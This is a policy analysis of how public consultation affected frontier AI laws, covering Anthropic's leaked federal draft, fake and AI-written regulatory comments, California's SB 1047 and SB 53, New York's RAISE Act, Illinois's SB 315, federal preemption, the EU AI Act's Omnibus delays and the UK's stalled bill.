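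On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that he had not read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* also reports that he admitted the preemption language was too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

The leak partly served as a consultation, because outsiders found specific weaknesses in a few days and the company promised to correct at least one. No legislature had adopted the bill, so the episode is evidence of Anthropic's access rather than of capture. But if Politico had not obtained the draft, the offices that received it might have copied the preemption clause without hearing these objections. A government can't count on leaks, and a company less concerned about its reputation for safety might have ignored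 the criticism.

A more open process need not take long. In June 2026, House lawmakers published a draft AI bill to get feedback from experts and the public before introducing it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft apparently became the FRONTIER Act the following month.

But publishing a draft does not stop anyone from lobbying in private, and consultation can make a deal reached elsewhere look respectable. Some participants in the EU code worried about this. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while a representative of another group told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let the companies "rubber stamp" the result but leaving might make it worse. Consultation therefore protects better against capture when officials also publish their private contacts and the changes that followed.

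### Mass, fake and AI-written comments

Anyone can answer an open call for comments, so campaigns can flood it. Three practices are easy to confuse. In a mass comment campaign, real people send a letter that an organisation wrote for them. A fake comment uses an invented identity, or a real person's name without permission. An AI-written comment may be honest or fake, depending on who sends it and whether they hold the view it expresses.

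In notice and comment, a thousand copies of an objection carry little more legal weight than one. Tran and colleagues removed mass comment campaigns from their collection partly because earlier research had found that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. According to Judge-Lord, most of these campaigns come from public interest coalitions. A campaign may still help an organisation recruit members or show politicians that people care.

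The best-known flood of comments came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry generated about 8.5 million of the fakes, many using real people's names without their consent. On the other side, a college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

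The fake comments probably did not change the result, because the FCC's majority already favoured repeal, but they made it harder to learn what real commenters thought. A Stanford study excluded form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7% of the remaining comments, about 800,000 in total, opposed the repeal, which the FCC went ahead with anyway.

Much of the 2017 flood was easy to spot because the comments repeated the same sentences, a clue that language models remove by varying the wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. Weiss submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments, and later withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

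The more serious problem may be comments that deserve an answer, because opponents of a rule could use large numbers of them to delay it without persuading anyone. Until recently, a detailed technical objection took an expert days to write, which limited how many an agency received. A model can now produce thousands, some of them sound and others based on studies that do not exist. Without AI to help read them, an official who spends 20 minutes on each of 10,000 comments would need over 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An agency that overlooks one good objection could lose in court, as the Food and Drug Administration did over smoked fish.

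Other public bodies that must handle submissions from the public face similar pressure. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudswoman and other EU offices that handle complaints have been discussing the effects of generative AI and possible new ways of working.

AI could also make consultation fairer. Many of the civil society groups in the EU process had only one or two people to follow all the drafts and meetings, and complained of short deadlines. A model could help them analyse a new draft in an afternoon and write the detailed comments that regulators value. Large companies have the same tools, so the work of drafting would matter less than it does now. These companies would still have the advantage of private meetings and unpublished data about their own models.

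## Frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed frontier AI statutes, and California comes closest to a before-and-after test of consultation. Its legislature passed a first bill, SB 1047, after the usual committee hearings, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. They published a draft report, took comments and revised it, and a second bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, apparently without a comparable consultation. The three laws use much the same tools, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

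### Two bills by the same senator

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both Californian bills. Each covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only well-funded developers can afford. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the final vote, describes how they differed:

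| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above the computing threshold that cost more than $100 million to train | All developers above the threshold, with the fuller duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | Adopt safety and cybersecurity protocols, and be able to shut the model down | No required safeguards, but large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
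| Before release | Assess the model, and do not release it if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the model, with a summary of any risk assessments from large developers |
| Independent checks | Hire an outside auditor | Disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing risks |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models with power to make rules | The emergency services office receives incident reports, and the technology department advises on definitions |
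| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

For a developer that spent $500 million on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a repeat. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the same training cost. But the penalties cover different conduct. SB 1047's would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, while SB 53's apply when a developer fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

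SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue developers for damages. SB 53 has no such provision. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that Wiener ended one social media post about the new bill with "No liability". People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but SB 53 doesn't make it easier for them to do so.

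SB 53's central requirement is a framework explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out largely on its own, or a model escaping control. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them some reason to commit to little.

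### What the comments changed in the report

Newsom's expert group had three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They published their draft report on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. According to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, anyone could respond by answering five questions on an online form.

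*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, final version, 17 June 2025) reports that academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 responses received. The balance was far more even than in the informal contacts before EPA's toxic air rules.

The final report lists what changed after the draft:

- On transparency, the group acknowledged that mandatory disclosures could face First Amendment challenges. It also discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees.
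- It made clear that the "safe harbors" it favoured, which are protections from legal action, were for outside researchers who test models and not for AI companies.
- It put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that a flood of minor reports would not hide the important ones.
- It criticised more strongly the practice of deciding which models a law covers from training compute alone.
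- It added several paragraphs of new evidence on the risks of frontier models, and a fuller discussion of how state and federal policy fit together.

Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, warned that safe harbours limiting a company's liability were "a risky bet" while so little was known about AI risks. The clarification about researchers addresses that worry, so their comment may have made a difference, though others may have raised the same point. The group published its summary of the comments without names, so outsiders can't check whose requests it accepted most often.

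Bommasani and colleagues attribute the revisions to further review and the pace of AI development as well as to the comments. They also say the group still disagreed with many of the critiques. None of the changes they list reverses a recommendation, so the comments seem to have made the report more precise and legally careful without changing its direction.

The consultation probably delayed California's legislation very little. The group published its final report about nine months after the veto, and the comment window took up only three weeks of that time. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature's session ended, so a replacement had to wait for the new session, and California's legislature passes many of its major bills in September. Wiener would therefore have been waiting during most of the experts' work even without the consultation.

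### Which bill the Senate approved by 37 to 0

According to legislative documents, the Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 on 28 May 2025. The vote doesn't show that the second attempt had united everyone, because it came almost three weeks before the final report and was on a very different text. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, described SB 53 at that stage as a whistleblower bill. It also contained CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, but did not yet include the safety frameworks, the reports on new models or the duty to report incidents.

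Wiener had added them by 8 July, citing the working group's recommendations. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee's amendments of 16 July then added annual outside audits from 2030, a duty to report imminent dangers within 24 hours, and yearly public summaries of incidents. The committee cited the working group's report in explaining several of these changes, and passed the bill by 10 votes to 0.

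On 5 September, a week or so before the final vote, new amendments removed much of this. According to the committee's September analysis, they were meant to address opponents' concerns. They removed the audits and contractors' whistleblower protection, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and instead let the technology department make recommendations.

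A change of a few words in the definition of a safety incident narrowed what developers must report. The July text covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the final text, a developer has to report a theft of the weights only if it leads to death or injury, and by the time anyone knows that it has, it may be too late to do much about the stolen model.

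The public had little chance to react to the September amendments. The committee heard the bill six days after they appeared and warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener later could not recall key details of the last-minute whistleblower changes. The newspaper asked for records of the committee's communications with Wiener's office, but the committee withheld them under a legal exemption. The process for the EU's code of practice was similarly open at the start, with private access near the end.

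Both chambers then had to approve the rewritten bill. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes that vote as bipartisan. The unanimous vote in May came before the rewrite, so it isn't evidence of support for the duties that now make SB 53 important.

### Why the second bill became law

Weaker content is probably the largest part of the explanation, since SB 53 dropped the provisions that opponents had attacked most. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that venture capital firms and trade groups had campaigned publicly against SB 1047's liability provisions, and had misleadingly suggested that developers could go to jail for misuse of their products. They complained about paperwork, trade secrets and inconsistent state laws in SB 53's case, mostly in private meetings with Wiener's office. Companies will spend much less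 to avoid paperwork than to avoid liability for a disaster.

States that held no such consultation also retreated to lighter duties, so the retreat can be explained without a working group. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that after governors vetoed or derailed several broad AI bills, legislators came back with narrower ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills on frontier AI had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

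Newsom's veto message only partly fits this explanation. He objected that SB 1047 covered just the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might prove equally dangerous. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties, so it does even less about small models. But Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to even basic uses of a large model, and SB 53 met that objection.

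Industry lobbying mainly influenced the bill's content. It explains the September cuts well, but not why a bill passed at all. Even after those cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted, among other things, at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic, by contrast, supported SB 53 and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed. This helped the bill pass, but it also suggests that SB 53 requires little that leading developers weren't already doing. Such a law could last a long time simply because companies can comply at little cost.

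Federal policy had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had cited forthcoming guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and said that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. By the summer of 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress had passed nothing to replace it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* recounts. California therefore had more reason to act, and for the moment no federal moratorium prevented it.

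The evidence about AI had also changed. Newsom had asked for a law informed by "empirical trajectory analysis", and developers supplied some of that evidence in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues included both in the final report. The working group thus gave legislators an official summary of warnings they would have heard about anyway.

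Consultation clearly influenced the design of SB 53, because Wiener and the Assembly committee took several of their additions from the working group's report. It also gave political cover to Governor Newsom, who had vetoed one AI safety bill and needed a reason to sign another. He had chosen the experts himself, so he could hardly dismiss their advice as uninformed. Anthropic and Wiener's office both cited the working group when they argued for the bill.

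But the report did not protect the parts of the bill that companies disliked most. Legislators removed the audits, even though the group had stressed independent evaluation. They also set a threshold of $500 million in revenue, against the group's advice not to base thresholds on company size. The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, quoted the report's passage on DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with a powerful model, to argue that a revenue threshold would miss real dangers. Both sides can cite an expert report, and legislators can still choose which parts to follow.

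All of these conditions changed between the two bills, so one veto and one signature are not enough to tell which of them made the difference. Consultation probably made it easier for Newsom to sign a transparency law, but it is unlikely to have saved SB 1047 with its audits, damages and release ban intact.

### New York's bargain with the governor

New York offers a rough comparison because its legislature did not wait for an expert group. It passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before California's final report. The original bill required developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. With penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, it was much tougher as written than the final SB 53.

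Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill with legislative leaders before signing it, and the legislature then passes them as a separate amendment. The public has no formal role in these talks. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the rewrite used only 12 lines of text to bring in wording from California's weaker law, during a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign by technology interests in both states.

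New York's RAISE Act now sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It still requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold that applies to the main duties in California's SB 53.

New York therefore adopted nearly the same law as California without a similar consultation. This is further evidence that a governor's signature depended on lighter requirements, but it is weakened by the fact that New York borrowed text California had produced after consulting. Hochul could point to a law that another large state had already adopted and at least one major developer had endorsed.

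Skipping the consultation did not save New York time either. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's passed SB 53, but the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. Bargaining after the vote took six months, and the amended law then gave developers another year to prepare.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. California's legislature had considered and dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030.

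California's working group had argued for outside assessment, and the state's legislature removed the requirement, but Illinois adopted it ten months later. This complicates the idea that only the weakest possible law can pass. The working group's advice may have influenced Illinois legislators, or they may have taken the idea from SB 1047, the original RAISE Act debate or their own earlier bills. The working group noted in its report that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering annual audits.

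The amount of public input before each law differed considerably:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input | Open comments on an expert report, then committee hearings | Ordinary legislative process, then private talks with the governor | Apparently only the ordinary legislative process |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
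| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Required outside audits | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |

California consulted more than Illinois or New York, but Illinois's law is stricter on audits and New York's requires faster incident reports. That counts against the idea that consultation produces stronger laws, but both states legislated later, when models were more capable and companies had already accepted the basic idea. Legislators were then arguing over what to add to California's law, which is easier than arguing over whether to have one.

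### Whether copying protects the laws

Other states may follow. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports on legislation in Michigan and Massachusetts similar to SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in California and New York could better withstand attempts at federal preemption.

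This is politically plausible. The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't follow 50 different laws, which is weaker when the main laws agree. A developer that has written a framework for California can use most of it in New York and Illinois. Each new state law also gives that state's members of Congress a reason to oppose preemption.

Copying another state's law gives no legal protection. Congress could override 20 identical state laws on frontier AI as easily as one. Copying also means that the laws can all fail for the same reason. For instance, a broad victory for xAI in its challenge to California's AB 2013 could undermine the disclosure duties in all three frontier statutes. If the states had designed their laws differently, they might lose only some of those duties.

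Another drawback of uniformity is that it can lead a stricter state to weaken its law to match a more lenient one, as New York did with its penalties. Later states can also add duties, as Illinois did, but each addition makes the laws less uniform and strengthens the argument for a single federal rule.

### The threat of federal preemption

Congress has the clearest power to override these laws, and its members have repeatedly tried to use it. Wiener told The New Republic that the effort "keeps coming back". After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, House Republicans considered attaching one to the annual defence bill that autumn, then gave up.

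President Trump has also acted without Congress, signing an order against state regulation of AI in December 2025. A Justice Department task force now challenges state AI laws in court. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts Colorado's AI law, which dealt with automated decisions rather than frontier models, as the task force's first success. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is right about presidents, since an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, but less certain about agencies, because Congress can give an agency the power to preempt state law.

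States would find a federal statute much harder to resist. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Earlier preemption proposals would mostly have blocked state regulation without replacing much of it. This draft would impose its own duties on frontier developers, which closely follow SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

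People who wanted regulation disagreed about the plan. One safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The draft's rules resemble the state ones, so the objection is mostly to the other state laws it would block. Its ban on state laws about AI development could reach well beyond safety frameworks and would stop states from responding to new dangers for three years.

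The FRONTIER Act followed in July. The preemption clause in Anthropic's leaked bill shows that even a developer that had supported SB 53 was prepared to see federal law replace much of it. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2025 statement to California that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations".

This weakens one of the main hopes for consultation, that groups that helped shape a law will defend it later. A company may support a state law because it wants rules of that kind, or because it expects the law to become the model for a national one. In the second case, its support lasts only until Congress is ready to act.

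### The laws after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue for now but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A moratorium on state laws with no federal duties in return looks less likely than it did a year ago, while a deal that preempts state laws in exchange for federal safety duties may have become more likely.

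California's law is the only one of the three in operation. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a centrist policy group. New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers, but the New York and Illinois laws do not bind companies until 2027. xAI's lawsuit is the most serious one pending for all three laws, though it does not challenge any of them directly.

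It is still unclear how strictly California will enforce SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with contributors from the original working group, argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond California. From January 2027, the emergency services office must produce anonymised annual reports on safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' complaints. The technology department must also advise the legislature on whether to update the law's definitions.

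That last duty makes durability harder to measure. SB 53 is 14 months old, within the period when first amendments were most common in the European data. If the legislature changes the computing threshold in 2027, a dataset would record an early amendment, even though the law's drafters had planned for one.

Preemption raises a similar problem. SB 53 lets the emergency services office accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, so its drafters expected that federal rules might eventually replace part of the law. If Congress set a minimum standard, states could keep their laws and go further. If it set a maximum at roughly the level of SB 53, California would lose its statute but keep most of the policy, while Illinois would lose its audits, possibly before the first one took place.

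## The EU AI Act and the UK's frontier AI bill

The EU spent six years preparing and passing its AI Act, then postponed much of it before it applied. In 2024 the UK government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but it has not yet published a bill. Both have consulted outsiders many times, so they are useful cases of what long consultation achieves.

### Six years to a statute

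In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to advise it on AI. Their ethics guidelines were voluntary, but several of the principles in them, such as human oversight and transparency, later became legal duties. The main steps were:

| Date | Step | Outside input |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 to April 2019 | The expert group drafts and finishes its guidelines | More than 500 comments |
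| February to June 2020 | The Commission consults on a white paper setting out options for a law | 1,215 responses |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | About 300 responses to the published proposal |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position | No new open consultation |
| June 2023 | The Parliament agrees its position | No new open consultation |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the two reach a deal | No new open consultation |
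| June 2024 | The Parliament and Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August | |

No single group dominated the 2020 consultation. The Commission counted 406 responses from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society groups and trade unions, 152 from academic institutions and 73 from public authorities. About 42% of respondents wanted a new law, and only 3% thought existing laws were enough. They were more divided on the central design question of whether to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk uses of AI, with about 43% in favour and 31% doubtful.

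The Commission kept the limit in its proposal, which banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put detailed duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It required that people be told when they were dealing with certain other AI systems, and added no duties for the rest. The Commission had prepared an impact assessment, which its internal quality board rejected in December 2020 and accepted in revised form in March 2021.

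The open consultation on the white paper took less than four of the 74 months between the experts' appointment and the Act's entry into force. Bargaining between the Parliament and the Council took 38 months, from proposal to signature.

### The models the consultation missed

The white paper sorted AI systems by what people use them for. This works for a tool that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants, but not for a language model that can do both. On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the first language model to attract wide attention for its general abilities. The consultation closed 17 days later. It had hardly touched on such models, and the 2021 proposal had no specific duties for their developers.

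Legislators had noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. National governments were discussing general-purpose AI in the Council by late 2021. The Council's position of December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later.

ChatGPT turned the regulation of general-purpose models from a side issue into one of the main disputes over the Act. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules, and the dispute nearly prevented a deal. Under the compromise, developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose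 systemic risks, and its developer must also test it, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission never held an open consultation on these duties before they became law. Companies lobbied over them, but most outsiders got their first formal say on the code of practice, after the duties were settled.

The slow process did have one advantage. If the Parliament and Council had finished within 18 months, they would have adopted the Act in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT was released, and would probably have needed to amend it almost at once. This was luck, and a quicker law with a simple procedure for adding new kinds of model might have worked as well.

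### What the Omnibus postponed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025. The Parliament voted for its own amendments on 26 March 2026 and approved the text agreed with the Council on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That was eight months after the Commission's proposal and six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

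The following dates come from a summary by another law firm, Cooley:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
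| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement will in effect permanently exempt some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants. On the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it may never have to, unless it is substantially modified or is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply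 by August 2030.

The Omnibus also weakened some duties. AI built into machinery no longer falls directly under most of the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission will instead write safety requirements for it under the EU's machinery law. Companies must still take steps to train staff who use AI, but no longer have to ensure that those staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge. Some of the simpler compliance rules for small firms now extend to companies with up to 749 employees that stay below a financial ceiling.

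The Omnibus left the rules for frontier developers almost unchanged and strengthened their enforcement. The AI Office is now the main supervisor of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as chatbots. According to Orrick, the amendments also clarify the Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site.

The high-risk duties, the most consulted part of the Act, were delayed, while the duties on general-purpose models applied on time. But the high-risk duties affect thousands of companies across many industries, and only a few developers make the most capable general-purpose models. Developers also had the code of practice to show them how to comply, while companies with high-risk systems had nothing comparable. The delay therefore doesn't show that consultation made the high-risk duties fragile.

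### Why the dates moved

The official explanation is that the technical standards were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard turns that into something a company can test. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these documents by April 2025, but they were not ready. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) adds that member states had been slow to appoint their regulators and the bodies that check products before sale.

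Missing standards explain well why the high-risk duties were delayed and the duties on general-purpose models were not. They do not explain the relief for larger companies, the softer duty on staff training or the Commission's attempt to abolish a public registration requirement, none of which depended on a missing standard.

Pressure over competitiveness explains those changes better. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause that week, but four months later the Commission proposed a delay in the Omnibus, which it presented as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the burden on business. Yet the Commission expected the Omnibus to save only €297 million to €433 million, less than €1 per EU resident. Those direct savings are too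 small to justify it as economic policy, although a long delay may be worth a lot to particular companies.

A changed political majority looks less important than the other two explanations, although it is reasonable to suspect legislative drift because the European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right. The old Parliament had passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with the support of the main centre-right group, and Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed to postpone it. The new Parliament also made the Commission's proposal stricter in some respects. It initiated the ban on non-consensual sexual images, and together with the Council it kept the registration requirement in a simpler form and restored a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

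The legislators also loosened the law in places. They added the machinery exemption themselves, as the Commission's proposal did not amend the machinery regulation. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over how the Act should treat regulated products delayed it. The August deadline probably helped anyone who wanted a concession, because without a deal the duties would have begun before the standards existed.

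Late standards were probably the main reason for the delay, and concern about competitiveness was probably the main reason the Commission added other changes to it. The same parties, and some of the same people, now wanted something different from AI regulation than they had before. This fits Borghetto and Mäder's older evidence that major EU revisions follow such shifts in preferences, even though power had not clearly changed hands.

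### How the Commission consulted on the Omnibus

The Commission consulted before it proposed the Omnibus, though less directly than in 2020. Three consultations in the spring of 2025, on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy, included questions about simplifying digital rules and drew 718 responses in total. A four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package then drew 513, and a panel for small and medium-sized businesses drew another 106. Officials also held many private meetings.

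These numbers are not comparable with the 1,215 responses to the white paper, because most of the questions also concerned other laws. The Commission reports that feedback "converged on the need for a simplified application" of some digital rules. But it had asked about burdens and simplification, so it was likely to hear from those who wanted fewer burdens. The call for evidence closed on 14 October, five weeks before the proposal appeared, which left little time for the responses to change it.

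The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. But the negotiations involved two options for when the high-risk duties would start. The Commission wanted the start to depend on when standards or other support became available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The legislators preferred fixed dates. A conditional start could have brought the duties in sooner if the standards arrived early, while fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. An assessment could have compared these options and estimated how many systems would escape the duties by going on sale during the delay.

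The original consultation did not prevent the Omnibus, but its main result, a law that bans a few practices and regulates others according to their risk, is still in place. The amendments came just under two years after the Act entered into force, when the chance of a first amendment is typically high. They mostly changed when companies must comply, and the machinery exemption was the largest reduction in what the law covers.

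The 2020 consultation missed a practical problem. The Act set fixed dates for duties that companies could not easily meet without standards, but had no provision for late standards. Asking companies whether to regulate high-risk AI could not reveal that problem. A shorter consultation on the nearly final text, with the standards bodies and national regulators who had to implement it, might have revealed it.

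Whether the Act's framework lasts will depend on what happens before December 2027. If the standards are ready and the high-risk duties begin, the Omnibus will look like a correction to the Act. If the Commission asks for another delay, it will be hard to argue that the high-risk part of the Act has lasted in substance, because most of it will never have applied.

### The UK's missing bill

The UK first consulted on regulating AI without a new law. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, guided by five principles without legal force. The consultation received more than 400 written responses. In its reply in February 2024, the government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate for AI, but said it wanted to understand the risks better first.

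Labour promised to move faster. In its 2024 manifesto, it called for binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's planned laws, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within a year. It would make developers' voluntary agreements on safety testing binding and give the government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), more independence.

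The government was expected to consult on a draft first, but apparently never published one. In February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By June, Kyle wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright, which meant a delay of at least another year.

A consultation on copyright had contributed to this. From December 2024 to February 2025, the government asked whether AI developers should be able to train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded, and musicians, authors and publishers campaigned fiercely against the idea. The consultation gave ministers accurate information about the opposition, but they responded by combining copyright with frontier safety. This made the safety bill harder to pass, because it tied a bill that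 would affect a handful of companies to a dispute that affected whole industries.

Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department that had been responsible for the bill. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that members of the Lords then pressed ministers to explain their plans for AI and science. AI policy now has a minister in the cabinet, Kanishka Narayan, but there is still no bill.

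### Considering every option

Ministers did not rule a law in or out that autumn. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. A government spokesperson said existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

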